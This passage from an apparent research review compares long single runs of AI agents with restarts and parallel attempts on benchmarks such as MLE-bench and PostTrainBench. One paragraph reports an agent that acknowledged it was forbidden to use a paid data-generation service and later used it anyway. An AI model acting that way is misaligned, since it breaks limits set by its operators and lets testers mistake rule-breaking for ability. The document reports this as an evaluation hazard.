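Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of this kind cannot show that the hazard falls within tasks. He simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, then fitted a standard survival curve to all of them together. The fitted shape parameter was 0.53, which would normally indicate a steeply falling hazard, whereas a constant hazard should give 1. When Zhao used repeated runs from METR's data to separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in hazard within them, he found no evidence that the hazard fell within tasks for any model, though his method depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

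Real agents' results cluster strongly by task. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents in four combinations of model and scaffold. The intraclass correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means that all runs on the same task have the same outcome and about 0 means that outcomes are no more alike within tasks than between them. For agents like these, differences between tasks probably cause much of the flattening in an average curve, so a calculation based on that curve would greatly overstate the value of restarts.

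To estimate whether splitting a long run into shorter ones would help, a tester can record when each long run first succeeds and calculate the effect of splitting for each task before averaging across tasks. If c of n long runs on a task had succeeded by the sixth hour, the pass@4 formula uses c and n to estimate the chance that at least one of four six-hour runs would succeed. This assumes that the agent works the same way under both time limits, but an agent that knows it has only six hours might try simpler solutions first.

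### Learning, getting stuck and knowing when to restart

The hazard curve combines the effects of several processes. An agent can learn from failed experiments and reuse the data it has prepared or the models it has trained, which makes later hours more productive. It can also get stuck on a bad idea. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) notes that failed runs of coding agents tend to be longer than successful ones and to contain repetition and loops. In experiments for *AgentRewind* (2026), agents that kept working from their current state after a failed check stopped improving sooner than agents that restarted with notes from earlier attempts or returned to an earlier state.

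A failed attempt can make a language model less likely to succeed on later attempts if it stays in the model's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that succeeds 76.1% of the time from a clean start but only 11.3% of the time with a failed attempt in its context. Three clean attempts then have a 98.6% chance of at least one success, compared with 81.2% for three attempts in the same context. This calculation probably exaggerates the benefit of clean starts, because it uses the same success rates for every task. The tasks an agent fails the first time are harder on average, so it would do worse after a failure even if the context did no harm.

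Restarting also throws away good work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, found that resetting the code environment helped where agents had been doing badly and hurt where they had been doing well. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since a higher score is likely to follow an unusually low one anyway.

An agent could combine the benefits of short and long runs by restarting only the runs that will fail, but these are hard to identify early. Srinivasan and colleagues trained several models to predict from a run's first 20,000 tokens whether it would succeed. Among runs on the same task, the models distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. The researchers then used the recorded runs to simulate restarting after 20,000 tokens under a shared token limit. Continuing the first run was better in 216 of 224 settings, because a new run had to explore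 the code again and had fewer tokens left to finish.

Restarts could be worthwhile if they are well timed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that restarting at the right moment would raise expected success from 44% to 57% on the tasks it covers, assuming that nobody interrupts a run that is going to succeed. Restarting every run after ten steps lowered expected success by 7 percentage points, and so did restarting where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the run had gone wrong.

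An agent can also restart without losing all its earlier work. The method in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* clears the conversation but shows the agent its earlier code changes, which it can use or ignore. Srinivasan and colleagues report that, with one model, this raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting with nothing reached 66.8%. Such runs are not independent, so the hazard model and pass@k don't apply to them.

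### Running attempts in sequence or in parallel

Four six-hour runs have the same chance of success whether they run one after another or all at once, if each parallel run has its own machine. Lorenz proved more generally that n processors with a given deadline have the same chance of success as one processor with n times as long, if the deadline is a whole number of restart intervals.

Parallel runs finish sooner, which can matter more than saving machine time. The slow starter does best with one 24-hour run if only machine time matters. But if its user needs an answer in six hours, a single run has an 18.1% chance of success, and four parallel runs have a 55.1% chance.

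Sequential runs can use less computation than parallel runs because the user can stop after the first success. If the fast starter's user checks the result after each six-hour run, the agent makes 2.9 runs on average and uses about 17 hours instead of 24. Parallel runs use the full 24 hours unless someone monitors them and cancels the rest when one succeeds. In sequential runs, the agent can also pass on what it has learned to the next run, but then its attempts are no longer independent.

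A single long run can include several fresh starts. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by joelbkr, discusses this for RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks. Scores from single attempts there typically level off when plotted against the logarithm of time, while the best score from a growing number of attempts keeps improving. The post points out that agents on RE-Bench can usually see their scores as they work, so a scaffold could run short attempts one after another and keep the best one. When short runs beat a long one, the scaffold may therefore be using its time badly, and a better scaffold could close the gap without any change to the language model.

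### Choosing among the results

The formula for k runs assumes oracle selection, meaning that a correct result is always recognized if there is one. This holds for a Las Vegas algorithm, which stops only when it has a correct answer, but an agent's user has to choose among the results without an oracle.

Each of the fast starter's six-hour runs has a 21.7% chance of success, so a user who picks one of the four results at random has the same chance of getting a successful one, well below the 38.7% for a single long run. To do better than the long run, the user has to pick a successful result at least 62% of the time when at least one of the four runs succeeds. An agent in a long run also needs some skill at selection, as GPT-4o's falling medal counts on MLE-bench showed.

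## What do extra attempts and extra hours add to a score?

OpenAI's MLE-bench team tested the effects of extra attempts and extra hours in 2024, using GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold throughout. They changed the number of attempts, the time limit and the hardware one at a time. Agents now score several times higher than GPT-4o did, so the scores are out of date, but later tests have had many of the same problems.

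### The MLE-bench experiments of 2024

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o 36 times on each competition in the standard setup and used those runs to estimate how it would score with several attempts.

| Setup | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt, 24 hours, one GPU | 8.7% |
| Six attempts, 24 hours each (pass@6) | 17.0% |
| One attempt, 100 hours, one GPU | 11.8% |
| One attempt, 24 hours, no GPU | 9.1% |
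| One attempt, 24 hours, two GPUs | 10.2% |

Giving GPT-4o six attempts instead of one nearly doubled its medal rate, to about the rate o1-preview achieved with one attempt. Part of the gain probably came from avoiding failed runs. Only 54.9% of GPT-4o's runs ended with a valid submission, even though the agent could check its file any number of times. About 16% of the valid submissions won a medal. A second attempt gives the agent another chance to avoid a crash or a badly formatted file, even if its ideas are no better.

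For the longer limit, the researchers gave AIDE 100 hours per competition and raised the number of candidate programs it could generate from 500 to 5,000. (The paper's appendix lists a standard limit of 2,000 steps, so the increase may have been smaller.) AIDE would have had to finish a candidate every 72 seconds to generate all 5,000 in 100 hours. Hourly snapshots of AIDE's current best solution show that GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and the rest slowly after that.

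The size of the gain from 8.7% to 11.8% is uncertain. Chan and colleagues didn't state the number of runs for this test, so they presumably made their default of three per competition. Their two hardware tests, with three runs each, have standard errors of 1 and 2 percentage points. If the 100-hour result is about as precise, the gain is between 1.5 and 3 standard errors. Extra time probably helped, but the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger than three points.

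The medal count sometimes fell during the long run, when AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one that it rated more highly. Each extra hour gives the agent more chances to improve its solution, but also to make this mistake. Extra attempts can't lower a pass@k score, because a medal in one attempt counts whatever happens in the others.

Hardware made little difference to GPT-4o's score. It scored 1.5 points higher with two GPUs than with the standard setup, which is less than the standard error of the two-GPU result, and it did about as well with no GPU. Chan and colleagues had wondered whether the agent would train larger models when it had more computing power. The results suggest that computing power did not limit GPT-4o's score, which may also be why four times as many hours added so little.

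### Four short attempts and one long one

Four 24-hour attempts take 96 hours, about as long as the 100-hour run, but give GPT-4o a higher score. Its pass@4 is between 13.7% and 17.0%, compared with 11.8% for the 100-hour run. The upper bound is its pass@6. The lower bound comes from the straight line between its pass@1 (8.7%) and its pass@6, which at k = 4 gives 8.7 + 3/5 × (17.0 − 8.7), or about 13.7%. Pass@4 must be on or above this line because pass@k is concave in k.

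This comparison is unfair to the long run because pass@4 counts a medal if any of the four submissions wins one, while AIDE had to choose the long run's submission itself. A user who picked one of the four submissions at random would win a medal in 8.7% of competitions on average, the same as with one attempt.

To match the long run, the user would have to pick a winning attempt in 69% to 86% of the competitions where at least one of the four attempts won. Picking at random would succeed in 51% to 64% of them, because more than one attempt often wins. So the user would have to choose better than chance, though not perfectly, and the validation scores might or might not be good enough for that.

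The long run could also be scored with an oracle, using the share of competitions in which the agent had a medal-winning solution at any hourly snapshot. That share is at least 11.8%, and probably higher, because the agent sometimes lost medals it had already won.

### Agents that stop early

Extra hours add nothing if the agent has already stopped. GPT-4o often ended its runs early in the MLAB and OpenHands scaffolds, even though it was told to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours and saw the remaining time after every turn. Chan and colleagues even reworded the description of MLAB's tool for ending a run to say that the agent should use it only after trying everything else. When a run ends early, a second attempt might still improve the score.

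Newer models also stop early. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one H100 GPU, a much faster chip than MLE-bench's A10, to train a small language model to do well on a particular benchmark, such as maths problems or short programming tasks. The agents started with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each agent faced 28 tasks, one for each combination of four base models and seven benchmarks. On a weighted average of the benchmark results, the base models scored 7.5% before this training, the best agent's models scored 23.2%, and the versions that the base models' own developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%.

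Several agents used less than half of their ten hours. The effort setting in this table controls how much a model reasons as it works.

| Agent's model | Time used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium effort | 53 minutes | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high effort | 1 hour 39 minutes | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | typically 2–3 hours | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | typically 2–3 hours | 17.2% |
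| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, low effort | 3 hours 45 minutes | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, medium effort | 4 hours 3 minutes | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high effort | 5 hours 29 minutes | 17.2% |

Among agents that used the same scaffold, those that worked longer tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues suggest that encouraging agents to use all of their time might improve their scores. They may be right, but a more capable model could both work longer and train better, so the correlation does not show that longer runs cause higher scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max took longer at high effort than at medium effort and scored lower, though the difference is no larger than the variation between its medium-effort runs. The researchers think its extra reasoning filled its context, so it had to compress its history more often and lost useful information.

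The researchers also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents already scored about 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5's score stopped rising at a limit of about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max's kept rising up to ten. Since GPT-5.1 Codex Max used only about four of its ten hours on average, some of its gain may have come from planning differently for a longer limit. The researchers tried a 20-hour limit too, but abandoned it because agents often stopped well before ten hours.

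The early gains may have been the easiest ones. Base models often fail these benchmarks by answering in the wrong format, and a short training run can fix this. Rank and colleagues expect that such fixes could raise an agent's score from 7.5% to around 30%, but that going much further would require harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model's outputs. An agent that knows only the simple methods would soon run out of things to try, however long its time limit.

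Longer runs also give agents more time to break the rules. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context by then. If a tester misses a violation like this, a longer limit may seem to have improved the agent's research ability when it only gave the agent time to cheat.

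### Misjudged running times

An agent can also use nearly all of its time but waste much of it. In another PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to make the base model Gemma-3-4B better at writing Python functions. It started by training the model on about 203,000 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the training was 38% complete and needed nine more hours. The training command then timed out, leaving the agent just under four hours.

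The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7% accuracy. With 48 minutes left, it trained again on up to 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. All the improvement came in the last four hours. An estimate from the first few minutes of training would have shown that the original plan could not work.

GPT-4o and the other models that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 had similar problems. They rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run and sometimes overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended the run early.

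Agents can also make the opposite mistake and stop a program that is working. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to write software for analysing videos of fruit flies. In four cases, an agent mistook CPU time for elapsed time, overestimated how long a training run had lasted by a factor of 13 to 42, and stopped the run. CPU time is the total time that all the processor's cores spend working, so a program that keeps 20 cores busy for one hour uses 20 hours of CPU time.

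Another agent stopped a training run after three passes through the data because it thought progress had levelled off. It switched to a different method, which did worse at first, and let that one continue. An agent with this kind of judgment might not benefit much from a longer time limit, since it can abandon a slow but promising method long before time runs out.

An extra attempt can make up for a run that ended by accident, but extra hours can't. In two of 27 trials with the Claude Code scaffold, for example, the agent mistakenly shut itself down while trying to stop a program.

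### Whether an agent can measure its progress

More time helps only if an agent's later versions are better than its earlier ones, or if it can recognise its best version and submit it. Horstmann and colleagues compared tasks that differ in how easily an agent can check its work.

In keypoint tracking, the agent had to locate 21 points on each fly's body. It had labelled examples and a clear error measure, as in most Kaggle competitions. In every trial with more than one version, the last version was better than the first, and the agent submitted its best version in nine out of 11.

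In the body tracking task, the agent had to follow several flies through a video without any labelled examples, so it had to decide for itself what a good result looked like. In six of eight trials, it submitted a version that was worse than an earlier one, and in four of those six, the final version was worse than the first. The agent often looked at images of its results, but misread them or dismissed visible errors as harmless.

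MLE-bench competitions resemble keypoint tracking in that each comes with training data and a metric. The benchmark's time experiments may therefore overstate how much extra hours would help on research problems where success is hard to measure. On such problems, it would also be hard to choose the best result from several attempts.

### Limits from four minutes to twelve hours

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested much shorter limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. It ran ten language models with freely available weights on four Kaggle competitions with tabular data, and took the median score of five successful runs for each model, competition and time limit. This gives 40 curves, one for each model on each competition.

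In 23 of the 40 curves, the median never got worse as the time limit increased. If time had no effect and the three medians came in a random order, only about seven curves would show this pattern. More time therefore seems to have helped overall. The other 17 curves got worse at some point, but with only five runs per median, many of these declines could be due to chance.

The gains from extra time were sometimes tiny. On one sales-related forecasting task, MiniMax-M2.1 had the lowest error of the ten models at every time limit. Its error fell by 1.6% when the limit rose from four minutes to ten, and by another 0.4% when the limit rose to twenty.

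Two problems make it hard to attribute these results to time. First, the agents received different instructions at each limit. Those for the longest limit, 20 minutes, focused on XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables, so higher scores there could come from better advice. Second, Pinchuk reports that average performance rises with the limit, but he rescales the scores at each limit so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This average would stay the same if every model improved by the same amount. The count of 23 curves avoids the second problem because it uses the original scores.

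In *TimeSeriesGym*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested time limits of several hours on tasks with data recorded over time, such as sales figures or brain activity. They ran GPT-4.1 with AIDE on six tasks, three times each, and raised the number of steps along with the hours.

| Limit | Valid submissions |
|---|---|
| 4 hours, 50 steps | 66.7% |
| 8 hours, 100 steps | 72.2% |
| 12 hours, 150 steps | 61.1% |

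These percentages correspond to 12, 13 and 11 of the 18 runs, so they show no clear trend. Cai and colleagues conclude that agents do not improve with more time. However, the share of submissions they classed as "reasonable" rose from 27.8% at the shortest limit to about 50% at the longest. A reasonable submission was one that beat the median human entry on the Kaggle tasks, or was a genuine attempt on the others.

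The increase from about five runs to nine could easily be due to chance, but that isn't evidence that the extra time was useless. A valid file is easy to produce, and an agent can often do it early, so the share of valid submissions would miss many improvements in quality. The experiment also can't show whether any gain came from the hours or the steps.

The same researchers removed the reminders of remaining time and steps to see whether the reminders affected how agents used their time. They found no significant difference, and the agents without reminders produced slightly more reasonable submissions. Telling an agent how much time it has left may not be enough to make it plan well.

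### How quickly newer agents win medals

A newer agent on MLE-bench won most of its medals well before the 24-hour limit. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes the agent, which uses the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview and up to two GPUs. It won medals in 70.2% of the benchmark's 75 competitions, averaged over three runs.

The Huawei team also recorded when each run first reached a medal-winning score on the 22 low-complexity competitions. The agent had reached one in 77.3% of runs after 12 hours and in 80.3% after 24 hours. With three runs on each competition, the second 12 hours added two medals to the 51 won in the first 12. The harder competitions may need more time.

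This measure is more generous than the hourly snapshots that Chan and colleagues used. A competition counts from its first medal onwards, even if the agent later replaces the medal-winning solution with a worse one, so the curve cannot fall. At 24 hours, the curve matches the medal rate the Huawei team reports as its main result for these competitions. Either the agent kept nearly all of its medals, or the main result counts them the same way.

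How quickly an agent wins medals also depends on its scaffold. The Huawei team removed two parts of theirs in turn. One part saves the agent's files and results as it works, and lets the agent return to an earlier state when its context fills up or it stops using its tools. In many scaffolds, a reply without a tool call ends the run, but this scaffold prompts the agent to choose what to do next. The other part controls which training programs may run and stops those that seem unlikely to produce anything useful in the time left.

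| Scaffold | Medals after 12 hours | Medals after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Without returning to earlier states | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Without control of training programs | 69.7% | 69.7% |

Neither reduced version gained anything in the second 12 hours. If the team had tested only those versions, it might have concluded that 12 hours were enough for the model.

The median times to a first medal show how each part helped. In a competition to detect toxic comments, the complete agent took 2.1 hours, compared with 5.2 hours when it could not return to earlier states. In a competition to diagnose eye disease from images, it took 5.2 hours, compared with 8.1 hours without control of its training programs. With a six-hour limit, most runs of the complete agent would have won a medal in the second competition, but most runs without that control would not. With a 12-hour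 limit, that difference would have disappeared. Each median comes from only three runs, so the times could vary a good deal.

In a long run, an agent can also build on earlier work that it would have to repeat in separate attempts. In a competition to tell icebergs from ships in satellite images, the agent first trained neural networks and later trained simpler models on the features those networks extracted. Its best validation loss, a measure of error, fell from 0.110 to 0.060 over the run.

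A short limit may hide the value of such work. The Huawei team took seven decisions from an earlier run and tried the alternatives for four hours each. One decision looked bad because the agent did worse after it in all three four-hour trials, but in the original run the same decision had led to a better result after 5.3 hours.

More hardware also seems to help more than it did in 2024. The Huawei team estimates from its records of GPU use that limiting the agent to one GPU would have reduced its medal rate from 70.2% to 63.6%. This may overstate the loss, since an agent limited to one GPU from the start might have used a smaller model and still won a medal.

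## Which does better when the total time is equal?

A fair comparison between several short runs and one long run needs the same model, hardware, total time and rule for choosing the final answer on both sides. The 2024 MLE-bench figures do not meet the last condition. In a matched comparison by Brilliantov and colleagues in 2026, the two sides tied when scored with an oracle, but the long run did better without one.

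### How the researchers divided 24 hours

Every method had 24 hours for each of 29 MLE-bench competitions, on a machine with one A100 GPU. Most tests used the model GLM 5.2.

The short runs were sessions with a six-hour limit. In each session, the agent could try out ideas cheaply, but it had to stop after one successful full training run. It then handed in one file of predictions, a validation score that it had measured itself, and a description of its design. The researchers combined these sessions into a 24-hour total in four ways:

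- **Best-of-N:** every session starts from nothing, and the submission with the best validation score becomes the final answer.
- **Chain:** each session tries to improve on the session before it.
- **Greedy:** each session tries to improve on the solution with the best validation score so far.
- **UCB1:** each session builds on a solution picked by a formula, which favours high scores but also solutions that few sessions have built on yet.

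The long run was a single 24-hour session, which the researchers call Malena. The agent could train any number of models and register any number of submissions. Whenever the agent stopped working, the scaffold sent it the remaining time and a prompt to continue. The submission with the best validation score counted here too.

A session can end well before its six-hour limit, so Brilliantov and colleagues counted only the time each Best-of-N session actually used. They drew finished sessions from a pool and added them to a simulated day until the next one would have exceeded 24 hours, then discarded that one. For example, sessions of 5, 3, 6, 4 and 5 hours add up to 23 hours, so a sixth session of two hours would not fit. A day holds at least four sessions and can hold many more. A user could do the same by starting a new session as soon as the last one finished. Counting every session as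 six hours would have allowed only four per day and made short runs look worse than they are.

### The result with and without an oracle

The main score is the agent's percentile, the percentage of human entries on the competition's leaderboard that did worse. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.30 (66.74 to 71.78) | 71.18 (69.02 to 73.46) | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
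| Best-of-N | 64.21 (61.19 to 67.07) | 71.04 (69.49 to 72.66) | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |
| UCB1 | 66.92 (64.30 to 69.36) | 70.89 (68.45 to 73.35) | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
| Greedy | 66.19 (63.43 to 68.71) | 68.98 (67.32 to 70.56) | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| Chain | 64.72 (61.97 to 67.42) | 66.87 (64.08 to 69.57) | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |

Under self-selection, the long session beat Best-of-N by 5.09 points (interval 1.34 to 8.98). Its medal rate was 59.4%, 11.9 points higher (5.6 to 18.6). It won medals more often in 11 competitions, less often in two, and equally often in the other 16.

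The separate sessions therefore produced solutions about as good as the long session's, but choosing by validation score often missed the best one. A single six-hour session averaged 55.15. Repeating it for a day and choosing with an oracle added 15.9 points, while choosing by validation score added only 9.1. Someone with a reliable way to check results, such as directly measuring how fast a program runs, might get nearly all of the gain from short runs.

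The long session's lead over methods that pass work from one session to the next was less certain. It beat UCB1 by 2.38 percentile points, but the interval (−1.06 to 5.88) includes zero. Its medal rate was 6.6 points higher (0.4 to 12.9). Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant difference among the four ways of combining short sessions.

These intervals describe uncertainty about these 29 competitions only, because the researchers resampled the runs (three or four per competition for the 24-hour methods) but kept the set of competitions fixed. A different set of tasks could change the results by more than the intervals suggest.

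### Why separate runs are harder to choose among

Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that validation scores from separate sessions are not comparable. The training data held back for validation is chosen separately in each session. If one solution scores 91% on easy examples and another scores 89% on hard ones, the second may well be better.

In a long session, the agent tends to keep one validation set and reuse its code. The researchers recorded 80 snapshots of one long session in a competition to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails. By the 17th snapshot, the agent had settled on a two-stage method. It spent the rest of the session improving parts of that method, so it could compare each version with the last on the same data.

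If this explanation is right, the selection gap should grow with the number of different validation methods, not just with the number of submissions. The researchers did not test this, but they tried three remedies on Best-of-N with a total of 12 hours.

| Remedy | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.56 | 67.99 | 5.4 |
| Strict instructions about validation | 63.74 | 67.57 | 3.8 |
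| A shared starting program | 61.24 | 63.26 | 2.0 |
| A shared hidden validation set | 61.55 | 66.03 | 4.5 |

For the shared starting program, a first session wrote a simple solution with a careful validation method, and every later session began from a copy of it. This produced the smallest selection gap, but only because the oracle score fell by 4.7 points. The answer the agent would have submitted got slightly worse, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

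The hidden validation set tests the explanation more directly. The scaffold held back the same examples in every session and kept their answers from the agent. If differing validation sets caused most of the gap, using the same set should have closed most of it, but the gap fell only from 5.4 to 4.5 points. The intervals (3.7 to 7.4 and 2.4 to 5.9) are wide enough that a large effect is still possible.

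Another possible cause is that a long session's later submissions are mostly small changes to earlier ones, so picking the wrong one makes little difference. Separate sessions can produce very different solutions, so a wrong pick matters much more. This would also explain why the gap was small for Chain, where every session continues the last one, and larger for UCB1, which keeps several lines of work open.

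### Noisy scores during a search

Noisy validation scores can do more damage when an agent also uses them to decide what to work on next. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an agent that improves a shared collection of solutions. Eight workers run at once, each with its own GPU, and each tries to produce a better solution from one or two earlier ones. A separate program scores every result on the same hidden tenth of the training data and uses another hidden tenth to pick the final answer.

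On 30 MLE-bench competitions with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, the agent reached a percentile of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the workers chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, it reached 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points, though the paper's text gives them as 13.0 and 18.4.

Earlier researchers had blamed such declines on gradual overfitting to the validation set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by picking the final answer with the same data used to guide the search. That worked almost as well as picking it with untouched data, and the test score kept rising. They concluded that inconsistent scoring had caused the decline, for example when a lucky split of the data made a weak solution look strong. Picking the final answer with an oracle would still have added about four points.

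Scoring solutions on a shared hidden set helped this agent far more than it helped Best-of-N, possibly because the agent uses scores to choose which solutions to improve. A misleading score then leads several workers to spend time on a poor solution. Best-of-N sessions don't see each other's scores, so better scoring can improve only the final choice.

### Results with other models

Brilliantov and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more models. Positive numbers in this table mean the long session did better than Best-of-N.

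| Model | Difference in percentile | Difference in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −3.97 (−7.98 to −0.35) | +7.9 (4.3 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +1.15 (−5.42 to 7.77) | +3.3 (−6.3 to 12.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +9.39 (3.36 to 15.98) | +12.8 (2.9 to 22.4) |
| GLM 5.2 | +5.52 (1.93 to 9.57) | +12.0 (5.7 to 18.4) |
| Kimi K3 | +4.51 (0.83 to 8.96) | +10.5 (4.3 to 18.1) |

The figures for GLM 5.2 differ slightly from those above, probably because the packing of short sessions involves random draws.

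Gemma 4 31B, the weakest of the five, had a higher average percentile with short runs but won more medals with the long session. This can happen if the long session does very well in a few competitions and badly in several others. A drop from the 50th percentile to the 10th lowers the average but does not change the medal count, because neither percentile earns a medal.

The researchers suggest that stronger models may make better use of the freedom of a long session. Gemma also has a smaller context window of 256,000 tokens, so it has to summarise its history more often and may lose details. To test how much this matters, they restricted GLM 5.2 to 64,000 tokens instead of a million on ten hard competitions. The agent summarised its history between 3 and 63 times per run. Its percentile fell from 77.1 to 73.5 and its medal rate from 57.5% to 50.0%, with widely overlapping intervals. Losing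 context seems to have hurt GLM 5.2 fairly little, although a weaker model might write worse summaries.

### Three long sessions on one machine

Several long sessions can also share one machine. Brilliantov and colleagues ran three at once on a single GPU for 24 hours, on 14 of the harder competitions. The hardware budget was the same as for one session, though three agents use more tokens.

The three sessions had an oracle percentile of 71.79, compared with 69.29 for one session. Under self-selection, the three sessions scored 67.77 and the one session scored 66.51. Chance could explain both differences.

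A 12-hour version showed the selection problem more clearly. Three sessions produced much better solutions than one, with an oracle percentile of 70.36 compared with 63.18. But the self-selected scores were almost the same, at 59.78 for three sessions and 58.84 for one. The gap between the oracle and self-selected scores was 10.6 points with three sessions and 4.3 with one, and this increase cancelled nearly all of the gain.

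Letting the three sessions exchange messages lowered the self-selected percentile to 58.91, significantly below the score of one session working alone. It had also lowered the medal rate in the 24-hour test.

### The length of each short run

The researchers chose the six-hour limit, and a different one might have suited Best-of-N better. They tested this with GLM 5.2 and a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro by varying the limit per session while fitting the sessions into six hours total. Single sessions scored higher with longer limits, but the combined Best-of-N score stopped improving once the limit reached three hours.

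The two results are consistent because a longer session does better, but fewer fit into the same total time. Beyond three hours, these effects roughly cancelled out. The hazard model predicted that a fairly wide range of run lengths could do about equally well. Raising a limit also changes little once most sessions finish before it, and when the researchers allowed 12 hours, the average session used far less.

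The test covers only a six-hour total. In the 24-hour experiment, Best-of-N improved quickly at first and then slowed, so its best session length there might be longer.

### A score at hour six is not a six-hour score

Running every agent once for 24 hours and reading off its score at hours 3, 6 and 12 would be much cheaper than a separate run for each time limit. Brilliantov and colleagues tested whether agents behave the same way whatever their limit, using a stripped-down version of the long session and the preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The prompts were almost identical but stated different time limits, and the agent was told how much time was left whenever it ended a turn.

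Agents with different time limits had clearly different scores at the same hour. The researchers think that an agent decides how long to explore based on how much time it expects to have. An agent with 24 hours might spend the first six comparing methods and training large models that are not ready by then.

The score at hour six of a 24-hour run therefore comes from an agent that was preparing for 18 more hours. Predicting the value of four six-hour runs from the early part of long runs has the same problem. The researchers scored this experiment only with an oracle, so it does not show whether the stated limit also changes how well agents choose their final answer.

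Giving an agent information about time can also lower its score. The researchers sent an agent running GLM 5.2 a short message after 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of a 24-hour session. Its self-selected percentile fell from 69.30 to 63.85, and its medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%. The researchers suggest that the unexpected messages distracted it. This drop brought the long session down to the level of Best-of-N, so its lead depends on details of the scaffold as well as on the length of the run.

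Agents seem to do better when they can check the time. The standard long session includes a tool that reports the remaining time and the state of the hardware, and another that runs programs in the background. The percentile was 65.33 with both tools removed and 70.47 with only the background tool removed, so the loss probably came from removing the tool that reports the time.

### What equal time leaves out

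One long session can cost more than several short ones that take the same total time, because each turn resends the session's history so far to the model. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the total resent grows with the square of the number of turns, so four sessions of a quarter the length would resend only a quarter as much in total.

Brilliantov and colleagues do not report what Best-of-N cost. With GLM 5.2, tokens make up 12% to 34% of the long session's total token and GPU cost, so short runs could save at most that share. The difference could matter more with a more expensive model.

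### Robot control programs

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in SEAR, their robotics study. They gave an agent either one full-length session or three fresh attempts, each a third as long. A judge that the agent could not access tested the programs from all three attempts on the same validation scenes, then graded the best one on new scenes. Using the same validation scenes made the attempts' scores comparable, unlike those in Best-of-N, so selection mistakes should have lowered the short attempts' final score less.

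RoboLab was the hardest group of tasks, with 105 cluttered scenes and two hours per task. This table also gives the median time to the agent's first success in a full-length session, excluding sessions in which it never succeeded.

| Model | First success | Best of three 40-minute attempts | One two-hour session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21 minutes | 48.5% | 46.9% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 36 minutes | 21.1% | 18.3% |
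| Claude Opus 5 | 58 minutes | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 59 minutes | 14.8% | 23.1% |
| Kimi-k3 | 88 minutes | 6.4% | 30.1% |

The models that usually needed more than 40 minutes did better with the long session. The two faster models scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher with short attempts, but these differences are smaller than the standard deviation between repeated long runs, so the result for these two models is closer to a tie.

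Wang and colleagues conclude that one long session scores higher than several short attempts when a short attempt would end before the first success. Their experiment measures the case that the hazard model calls a slow starter. On 18 tasks in which the robot had a hidden fault, such as a moved camera, they compared one hour with three 20-minute attempts. Claude Opus 5 typically first succeeded after 28 minutes, and splitting its time cut its score from 96.7% to 30.6%. Kimi-k3 needed 43 minutes but lost only 14 points, so the time to first success predicts which option scores higher better than it predicts the size of the difference.

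Long sessions had an advantage in both robot programs and Kaggle competitions, but for different reasons. In SEAR, many short attempts ended before the agent had a working program. In MLE-bench, six hours were enough to produce good solutions, and the difficulty was telling which one was best.

### Parallel workers that share their results

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also separated the effect of working in parallel from the effect of sharing results. In one version of their agent, eight workers started every solution from scratch and shared no results. In all three versions below, the final answer was selected using the same hidden data, and the scores are percentiles.

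| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, building on its earlier solutions | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight workers, starting from scratch each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight workers, building on shared solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

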